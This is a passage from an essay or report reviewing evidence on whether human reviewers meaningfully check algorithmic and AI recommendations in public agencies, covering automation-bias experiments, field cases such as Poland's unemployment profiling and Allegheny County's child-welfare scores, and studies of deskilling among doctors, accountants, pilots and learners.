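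In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared human, AI and combined recruiting, and found that human recruiters produced lists of candidates that were fairer by gender than the AI's. Recruiters who deliberated more produced fairer lists. But a recruiter who can draw up a fairer list than the AI won't necessarily notice what is unfair about a list the AI recommends.

### Errors that the reviewer has no way to see

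Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova studied whether people are more willing to use recommendations they can change, and whether they change them well. In their 2021 experiment, which they summarise in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs, 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted how well other people had done in a mathematics test. The students had a short profile of each person and could get an estimate from either a statistical model or a human. The researchers picked human estimates almost identical to the model's and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

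Students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate as it was, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. They also felt more confident in their predictions when they could adjust the estimate, but their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. They were less likely to adjust an estimate from the model than a nearly identical one from a human. Predictions based on the model's advice were also slightly less accurate, but that difference was not statistically significant. The argument that human involvement reduced accuracy therefore depends on the harm done by the adjustments.

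Students were also less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and when they did correct a large error, they made a smaller adjustment. Sele and Chugunova say this is probably the most problematic result, because large errors are the ones a human monitor is supposed to stop.

The students may have been unable to tell which errors were large. A model that predicts test results from a profile makes its worst mistakes about people who did unusually well or badly for someone with that profile. Someone who reads the same profile will probably find the model's estimate plausible. Trying harder wouldn't solve this, because a reviewer needs information that the system lacked, such as what the Nevada referee heard from the witnesses.

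It may also explain why the students deferred more to an algorithm than to a human while the Dutch participants didn't. The Dutch participants had a written evaluation that openly contradicted the score. With no such evidence, the students could judge the estimate only by its source.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

All of these systems gave a score, a grade or a choice of candidate. A language model can also write a fluent argument for a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with 1,372 participants in three studies, using questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5.

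For each of seven questions, participants could choose whether to open a chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation. Participants could then type any answer they liked.

The first study tested 359 people in a laboratory, about a third of them without the assistant. Those who had it opened it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People with the assistant were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it.

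Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes this from cognitive offloading, in which the tool supports a person's judgment without replacing it. The distinction makes sense, but Shaw and Nave mostly observed participants' answers, not how they reached them. A participant who read the chatbot's explanation closely and found it convincing gave the same answer as one who copied it without thinking.

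The 80% figure also overstates how often the assistant misled people, because many of them would have got the question wrong anyway. People answered 54.2% of questions incorrectly without the assistant and 68.5% when a faulty one was available, so the faulty assistant added about 14 wrong answers per 100 questions. People opened it on only about 53 of those 100. If it had no effect when they left it closed, it added about 27 wrong answers per 100 questions on which they used it, which is a large effect but only about a third of what the 80% figure suggests.

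Using the assistant was reasonable, since it was right about half the time and people working alone were right 46% of the time. People who had the assistant scored about 51%, averaged over its right and wrong answers.

The third study offered some of its 450 participants a small payment and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. The share of wrong advice they rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, though they still followed more than half of it. They also followed right advice a little more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

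| Share of questions answered correctly | Working alone | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback improved everything in the table, but people working alone improved most. As a result, wrong advice cost the motivated participants about 19 percentage points compared with working alone, whereas it cost the others about 12. (The figures for working alone in this study come from a single question per person, so they are less certain.)

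If people responded the same way to a more or less accurate assistant, one that was right 36% of the time would have left participants' accuracy unchanged in the first study. For the paid participants in the third study, it would have had to be right about 53% of the time. Skilled staff need a more accurate tool before it helps them, so a tool that would help an agency with poor caseworkers can reduce accuracy at an agency with good ones.

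In the second study, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question. They scored worse than people with unlimited time, but they didn't open the assistant more often, and when it was wrong they followed it about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). This doesn't fit the theory that hurried reviewers defer more. However, using the assistant also took up some of the 30 seconds, because participants had to open a chat, type a question and read the reply. A caseworker usually finds the recommendation already on the screen, so she needs extra time only to check it.

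Instead of accepting or rejecting a recommendation, officials can often say that they can't decide yet and ask for more evidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice makes people less willing to say they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy. If caseworkers react the same way, a recommendation could lead them to end an investigation early when they would otherwise have continued it.

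### Why the results conflict

The headline figures are hard to compare because people can agree with advice without relying on it. To measure how much the advice mattered, researchers need to know what people would have done without it.

| | How often people followed the advice | What people did without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, citizens | 11% dismissed the teacher with the algorithm's lowest score | No group without a score |
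| Gaudeul and colleagues | 55% chose the AI's favourite | 50% would agree by chance |
| Wilson and colleagues, severe bias | About 90% chose the AI's favourites | Chose white and non-white candidates equally often |
| Shaw and Nave, study 1 | 80% gave the wrong answer after consulting | 54% of answers were wrong |

Even with this correction, the Washington participants followed the AI much more than the European professionals did. This may be partly because the professionals already had a view of their own to compare with the AI's. Before showing them any recommendations, the researchers asked them which characteristics they valued in an applicant and showed them a summary of their answers. A reviewer who reads the draft before the file has no such view. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and neither tested this explanation.

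Difficulty seems to matter a great deal. The Dutch participants only had to notice that a teacher with a low score had a good evaluation. Shaw and Nave's participants had to solve a puzzle that more than half of people get wrong, and the assistant recommended the answer that had already tempted them. Officials face both kinds of case. A caseworker will probably notice a wrong date of birth in a draft, but she is much less likely to notice a plausible misreading of an eligibility rule, especially if she would have read the rule the same way.

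The experiments also differed in how good the advice was and what people knew about it. The Dutch participants read that the score was 95% accurate and mostly overrode it, while Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half the time and people mostly followed it. A reputation for accuracy therefore doesn't determine how people respond. The newer experiments don't suggest that people have become more careful as AI has improved, although GPT-4o is already an old model. Better models make fewer mistakes, but researchers planted the mistakes in these experiments, so the results mainly show what people do when they receive wrong advice. In real use, AI is also wrong much less than half the time, so people may be less vigilant at work than they were in Shaw and Nave's laboratory.

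The effect of expertise is less clear. The civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the citizens, but the scandal could explain that, and probably few of them had experience running a school. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment resisted the AI, but this lost them money and didn't prevent discrimination. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong answers, but in the second study scores on the same test made no difference. In both studies, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it.

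None of the participants' decisions affected a real claimant. Higher stakes could make reviewers more careful, as payment and feedback did in Shaw and Nave's third study. They could also make reviewers more afraid of disagreeing with an approved tool, and none of these participants had a manager who might ask why they had overridden it. When Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed some of the professionals afterwards, the interviewees said they saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines.

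The experiments were also very short. Participants made one decision in the Dutch studies, about three in Washington's, seven in Shaw and Nave's and twelve in the Joint Research Centre's. A reviewer who sees drafts every day could check more than that in a morning. A dozen cases are too few for anyone to learn that a system is reliable enough to stop checking, so the experiments can't measure how much people defer once they have learned this.

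## What do reviewers do in real public offices?

Evidence about people who have used a system for months has to come from working offices. An office can usually count how often its staff override the software, and it can sometimes measure how long they spend on each case and how many decisions it later had to correct. It rarely knows whether a particular recommendation was right. The number of corrections is a poor measure of how many were wrong, because most corrections start with a complaint.

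Some decisions also prevent anyone from learning whether they were right. A judge who jails a defendant before trial can't learn whether the defendant would have come back to court. A child-protection worker who decides not to investigate a phone call may never hear whether the child was in danger. Field data therefore mostly show how often reviewers agree with the software, and researchers need a lucky accident or a clever study design to tell whether the reviewers should have agreed.

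### Poland's three profiles

In 2014, the Polish government gave job centres in almost 350 towns and cities a program that sorted every unemployed person into one of three "profiles". According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the program used 24 pieces of information. Eight, such as age and gender, came from registration. A clerk collected the rest in an interview by matching what the person said to a list of fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers.

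In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska examined the scoring rules, which the labour ministry had tried to keep secret. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and a high total supposedly meant that someone was hard to employ. People with up to 22 points went into profile I and got little beyond help with finding vacancies. People with 23 to 59 points went into profile II and could apply for training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. People with 60 or more went into profile III and in practice lost access to most of this help, although they kept free health insurance without having to look for work. Women received one point for being women, so a man with 59 points could apply for a training course, while a woman who gave the same answers could not.

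The clerk had the final say on the profile, but early statistics suggested that clerks changed just under 1 in 100. Later research still put the share below 4%. According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks mostly lacked the time to consider the result in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. They had to give a justification only if they disagreed with the program. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from a Berlin research institute, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. (Jędrzej Niklas wrote both articles, so they aren't independent accounts.)

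The clerks approved nearly every result, even though many of their offices disliked the tool. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) attributes the 44% to staff rather than job centres. Automation bias doesn't explain the approvals very well. The clerks' behaviour looks more like that of McLaughlin and Spiess's judge, who follows advice she disagrees with because disagreeing is risky for her.

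The override rate also misses some of what clerks did. Niklas reports that many treated the computer as the final decision-maker, others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. They could adjust it without an override because they entered the answers themselves. Suppose a man has 61 points, four of them because he said that he registered mainly to get health insurance. If the clerk records instead that he wants help finding work, which earns no points, his total falls to 57 and he moves from profile III to profile II. The clerk is then counted in the statistics as agreeing with the computer. Researchers found that clerks sometimes influenced results through the data they entered, though nobody seems to know how often.

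It is unclear how many profiles the clerks should have changed, because the ministry never tested whether the profiles matched people's needs or their chances of finding work. The law called for help appropriate to each person's needs, but the ministry's internal documents show that its staff tuned the formula to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. They later retuned it to aim for 70% and 15%. If clerks reviewed every case carefully and changed 1% of profiles, the formula must have suited 99 people out of 100, which is hard to believe when it was designed to fill quotas.

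The clerks' power to override didn't stop the system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, had to go to court to obtain the scoring rules. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and the Human Rights Commissioner challenged the law in the Constitutional Court. In 2018, the court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the program could use. The government then abolished profiling, which had to end by December 2019. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that restricted access to help may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year before then.

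### False accusations in Michigan, risk scores in Durham

Michigan used software called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. By 2015, it had falsely accused more than 20,000 residents, according to *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). Many of them lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered, and at least one woman took her own life after the state demanded $50,000 in penalties.

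The error rates often quoted for MiDAS are about 93% for fraud findings that the software made alone and about 44% for findings that a person had handled. Human handling cut the error rate by about half if the two groups of cases were otherwise alike, but they may well have differed. A case might have reached an employee because the claimant answered the agency's letters, or because the evidence was unusual. "Handled" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a click. The figures therefore can't show how much human review achieved, but with about 44% of the handled findings wrong, it is hard to argue that having a person involved was enough.

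They also don't fit the idea that reviewers stop checking because the system is reliable. If anything close to 44% of fraud findings are wrong, checking one is worth the effort, provided that the harm to the claimant counts. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares six American welfare systems and argues that the decisive factor is who is harmed by the software's errors, which in Michigan was the claimants. Dedyaev notes that a single administrative decision started the Michigan system, while reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. He also thinks an agency has more reason to celebrate its accusations than to check them, because money saved and violations found are easier to present to politicians than harm prevented.

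Much less is known about HART, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which the police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017. It rated a suspect's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, and officers used the rating when deciding whether to charge the suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint. EDPS reports that officers frequently followed the tool and calls this a classic case of automation bias. Its evidence doesn't establish that, because officers would also have followed the tool frequently if it was usually right. EDPS gives no override rate and doesn't say how often officers followed a wrong rating. Wrong ratings are also hard to identify, because when a suspect is charged, nobody learns how that person would have done on Checkpoint.

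### Allegheny County's faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide whether to "screen in" each call, meaning send someone to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses public records to predict, on a scale from 1 to 20, the risk of events such as the child's removal from home. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher, the tool displayed a "mandatory" label, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

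The county later discovered that a technical fault had corrupted some of the tool's inputs, often by returning zeros in place of data. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. This gave them a set of real recommendations known to be wrong, which field researchers rarely have. They studied 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those where the law required an investigation.

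The screeners did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but they chose different ones. Among calls whose correct score would have earned the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. But they didn't simply obey it:

| Calls | Share investigated |
| --- | --- |
| All calls that the tool labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls that it labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
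| Calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Other calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

The screeners were especially good at catching danger the tool had missed. When a call should have had the mandatory label, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the fault had lowered its removal score by more than 12 points. Later events supported their judgment. Of the calls they investigated with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those with underestimated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

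Screeners were worse at handling false alarms. They still investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had labelled mandatory by mistake, and at lower scores an exaggerated risk made little clear difference to their decisions. That would make sense if screeners most fear failing to protect a child, but it means some families faced an investigation that the correct score would not have encouraged. But people don't always err towards severity. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations but to accept mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

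De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the screeners could often identify wrong scores, but I think the screeners may never have suspected that any particular score was wrong.

The screeners had heard the call, and they could open the same records from which the tool should have calculated its score. A screener who formed her own view from that material and gave the score only modest weight would agree with the correct score more often than with the faulty one, even if she never noticed the fault. She would still be doing a reviewer's job, and this also explains how staff could repeatedly work around the fault, apparently without reporting it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have spotted the fault if the screen had displayed the tool's inputs, but might also have trusted those inputs and stopped looking at the records.

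### Do overrides improve decisions?

Allegheny's screeners overrode the tool more often when it was wrong, but overrides may not be good in general. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied overrides by American bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). They had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, and lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would jail, so the researchers could base their estimates on the lenient judges' cases.

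About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked and to overreact less to striking events. Telling all judges to override more would probably make decisions worse, but forbidding overrides would waste the best judges' knowledge.

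Overrides can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in jailing grew after judges began to receive risk scores. The gap grew partly because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, and partly because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), Kosuke Imai and colleagues report a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge received a risk assessment in each case. Receiving it made little difference to decisions overall. Counting overrides would not reveal this. If the judge would have reached the same decisions anyway, even perfect agreement with the assessment isn't rubber-stamping, though the assessment isn't doing much good either.

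### An inquiry that asked about human involvement

Governments often have to answer the simpler question of whether people are involved at all. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked into the algorithms local authorities use in benefits decisions. According to Local Government Lawyer's *No evidence benefits claimants subjected to harms or financial detriment*, it found no evidence of harm to claimants. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said it was "our understanding that there is meaningful human involvement" before any final decision on entitlement.

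The ICO based this on consultations with technical suppliers, the Department for Work and Pensions and 11 local authorities chosen for their location and the size of their benefits workload. Many of the suppliers said they sold a simple algorithm to reduce paperwork, not AI. If so, reviewers may have had few recommendations to rubber-stamp. But the report mentions no inspection of case files, no override rates and no second decisions by independent staff. In 2015, a Polish official could have truthfully told a regulator that a clerk made the final decision on every profile. Bonner's advice to local authorities covered data accuracy, transparency and privacy risks, but none of the reported steps would let an authority find out whether its reviewers ever disagree with the software.

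### Software that decides too early

None of these offices used a language model, but unemployment agencies are now starting to. Afane and colleagues report that Colorado has piloted AI tools to help its staff decide claims, and that New Hampshire is testing an assistant that collects fuller information at the start of a claim. They used Colorado's official training materials to write test cases in which a claimant was clearly eligible, clearly ineligible, or impossible to judge without more facts. They then gave four leading AI platforms the relevant law and guidance. When facts were missing, the platforms correctly declined to decide only 15% of the time on average. More elaborate instructions made them decline even in clear cases. A method that made the software list missing information before deciding raised accuracy across all cases to 89%.

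This test covered the software, not its reviewers, but it shows which mistakes reviewers will have to catch. For example, the software writes "not eligible" in a draft when it should write "ask the employer for the attendance records." The reviewer can't find this mistake by checking the draft against the file, because the records are missing from the file, so she has to remember what a complete file contains.

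Afane and colleagues write that people can override mistaken outputs only when the system clearly signals its uncertainty. Allegheny is a counterexample, since its screeners saw a number with no such signal. But they also had the call and the records, and a signal may matter more to a reviewer who has only the draft.

### Why Allegheny's staff intervened and Poland's mostly didn't

*How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, groups the influences on frontline oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Comparing Poland with Allegheny suggests which of these mattered most, but two offices are too few to be sure.

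| | Polish job centres | Allegheny hotline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent information | An interview, recorded as fixed answers | The call and the full public records |
| Time | Mostly too little to consider the result | Enough to inspect the records |
| Experience without the tool | Staff assessed people themselves before 2014 | Staff screened calls themselves before 2016 |
| Authority | Could change a profile, but feared repercussions | Needed approval to reject a mandatory label |
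| Overrides | Just under 1% of profiles in early statistics | 34% of mandatory labels |

The override rates aren't directly comparable, since Allegheny's covers only the calls that the tool rated most dangerous, but the gap is large. Formal authority can't explain it, because on paper a Polish clerk was freer to disagree than an Allegheny screener, who had to persuade a supervisor. The consequences of disagreeing seem to have mattered more. Allegheny didn't expect its screeners to follow the score in every case, and intended the tool mainly for calls that didn't contain enough information. Poland's ministry wanted more uniform decisions, and every override made them less uniform.

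Reviewers seem to need both information and time to question a recommendation. The Polish clerk met the unemployed person, whereas the Allegheny screener did not meet the family. But the clerk spent the interview filling in the program's questionnaire and had little time left to ask whether the result made sense. An agency that wants her to use what she learned has to give her time to do so. Saxena and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after eight months in a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest, where they attended 55 meetings and studied four algorithms in daily use. They found that algorithms could support caseworkers' discretion if the agency's procedures fully backed them, but that relying heavily on algorithms to run those procedures could damage that discretion.

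Training is harder to judge, because both offices employed people who had done the work unaided. Such work can take a very long time to learn. A claims processor in California, asked why he kept passing questions to senior colleagues, told a researcher that he had only been there for 17 years. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that earlier experience helped Allegheny's screeners read the raw records, and wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

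## Do people lose, or never gain, the skill to decide alone?

Allegheny County can't rely forever on screeners who learned the job before the tool arrived. Those screeners may get worse at the work the tool now does for them, and their replacements may never learn to do it.

The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to step in only when something unusual happens. By then the operator is out of practice, because the machine has been doing the ordinary work. Bainbridge concluded that automating a plant increases its operators' need for training. She also noticed that the operators of her day had run their plants by hand before automation, and that later generations wouldn't have that experience.

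The Nevada referee needs her skill more often than Bainbridge's operator did because she has to judge every draft. She will struggle to see that a draft is wrong if she couldn't have decided the appeal herself. Working through the files keeps her in practice, but if she rubber-stamps them, she gets no practice and catches fewer errors when she does look, which gives her even less reason to look next time.

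To show that people have lost a skill, researchers have to measure the same people's unaided work twice. To show that newcomers never learned it, they need a comparison group of similar newcomers who learned without the tool. Failure to learn may matter more in the long run. If a tenth of an office's staff leave each year and their replacements learn only from the software's drafts, those replacements will be the majority after seven years, even if the veterans forget nothing.

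### Doctors who found fewer adenomas

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the appointment, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it.

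Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months or so afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648). The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

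*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling, so it matters whether the AI caused the drop in this one. There are good reasons to doubt that it did. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 of the relevant colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

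Detection was also lower than expected on days with the AI on. An earlier trial had found that this AI raised detection by about 20%. If the patients were similar and the doctors had become worse only at working without the AI, they should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients with its help. They found them in 25.3%, which is less than they used to find unaided, though that difference could be chance. Either the doctors had become less careful even with the AI on, or the patients had fewer adenomas to find.

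By my calculation, the five women among the nineteen doctors also account for about two thirds of the overall drop. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall on their own, and Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility for the centres that started with the highest rates.

One of the published objections in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) is that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, which would be odd if they had lost skill. But they found only about six per 100 colonoscopies, so the study could easily have missed a moderate fall in that rate.

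Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That seems more plausible than doctors with an average of 27 years' experience forgetting in three months what an adenoma looks like. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that when a tool reliably takes over one part of the job, doctors shift their attention to the others, and that this is dangerous only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when the tool fails. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

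A Norwegian trial tested whether such a drop lasts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that correlates with adenoma detection but depends on the doctor's own estimate of polyp size.

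| Share of patients with a finding | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group became significantly worse. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. That fits the idea that the Polish doctors lost focus rather than skill. But the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

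The trial's results for the less experienced doctors are less informative than they seem. The AI helped these doctors while it was on, but most of their apparent improvement afterwards disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. They had worked for an average of 17 more months by then, so one might expect them to have improved. They may have already reached the level at which detection stops improving, or the AI may have held them back. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no group of trainees who never used AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's long-term results reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors can improve over three years for reasons other than AI.

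We can only infer from these studies what might happen to caseworkers. A caseworker who handles some claims with software and others without might relax on the unaided ones, as the Polish doctors may have done. But deciding whether a text message amounts to a dismissal is very different from spotting a growth on a moving image.

### What accountants and pilots forgot

Accounting is closer to casework. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a firm whose accountants relied on software to manage fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. When the firm withdrew the software, the accountants struggled to do the work themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the problem earlier, because the software had kept producing results. The accountants had trusted it, paid less attention to what it did, and gradually become less able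 to judge its output. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) similarly argues that workers who use AI may notice their expertise has eroded only when they need it.

We can't tell from one firm how common this is. When a whole office struggles, it is also hard to distinguish people who forgot the work from those who joined later and never learned it. But the case suggests that an agency shouldn't be reassured when its staff feel competent.

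For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested which skills fade by having airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually left to automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising a failed instrument. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots may keep these skills if they stay mentally engaged while the automation is flying.

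Casework consists almost entirely of this kind of thinking. If caseworkers resemble pilots, they could lose much of their skill, depending on whether they follow the reasoning in each case or just sign. This is a fairly loose inference from aviation. A pilot who loses track of her position has seconds or minutes to recover, while a caseworker can look up a forgotten rule. But she has to realise that she needs to look it up, and Casner's pilots seemed to lose that sort of skill.

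Losing some skills is harmless. Few people mind that accountants no longer add columns by hand, and van de Sande and colleagues compare medical AI to calculators and autopilots. The comparison works for tasks that the organisation has handed over completely, but not when it still relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes, because catching them takes some of the skill that person has stopped using.

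### Newcomers who learn with the tool

Auditors provide some early evidence about whether people gain the skill in the first place. Carlin Dowling, Stewart Leech and Robyn Moroney compared auditors from different firms in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* (2008). Some firms used software that led auditors through fixed steps, and others used software that gave them more freedom. When the auditors had to identify a client's main business risks without the software, those who normally worked with the more restrictive systems did worse. The firms may also have hired and trained people differently, so the software might not be the whole explanation. The software wasn't AI in the current sense, but the study is relevant because the systems differed in how much of the thinking they left to the auditor.

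Experiments can deal with the problem of different firms by assigning the tool at random. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with high-school pupils practising mathematics. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that access to a standard ChatGPT interface raised pupils' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades on a later exam without AI by 17%. An AI tutor that gave hints raised other pupils' practice grades without lowering their exam grades. The experiment used GPT-4, a model from 2023. A more accurate model would probably raise practice grades further, but it wouldn't obviously help a pupil who copies the answer.

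In a similar experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half were allowed an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. It was based on GPT-4o, the 2024 model that Shaw and Nave also tested. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with the assistant weren't significantly faster, and they scored an average of 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a difference of about 15 percentage points. (Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a slightly larger gap.) The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a code reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned this skill because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

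Scores varied a lot with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the programmers into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes on the tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
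| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The top group's result is encouraging because its members worked rather like conscientious reviewers, letting the AI produce a draft and then making sure they understood it. But the group had only two members. The programmers also chose how to use the assistant, so the high scorers may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The other two successful groups scored about the same as people without AI, so they avoided a loss but gained nothing. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the differences would have lasted.

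A longer experiment with practising patent lawyers is probably more relevant to public decisions, since much of their work is legal drafting. Yao describes how Autor and colleagues (2026) gave some of them AI for three months. Lawyers wrote better drafts with the AI. In a later task without it, the senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who hadn't. The junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but their scores were more often either good or poor. Autor and colleagues concluded that AI had sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

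Officials may respond in the same way, though this is an inference. If they do, an agency that looks only at average performance could miss the problem. Some new referees would learn faster from the drafts than from a busy supervisor, while others would learn very little, and both groups would hand in equally polished rulings.

Newcomers may also lose contact with the people who used to teach them. Yao cites Beane's 2019 research on robotic surgery, where trainees became less necessary because the expert surgeon controlled the procedure from a console. Something similar may be happening in offices. Most software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI tends to be shallower. In 12 of 13 accounts, questions about how to write a piece of code no longer reached senior colleagues because the AI answered them. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) reports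 that some recruiters, especially junior ones, seemed afraid or unable to do parts of their job without AI. These are impressions from interviews, and people can misjudge how much they have learned. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, though, the programmers without AI both reported learning more and scored higher.

### Players who got better

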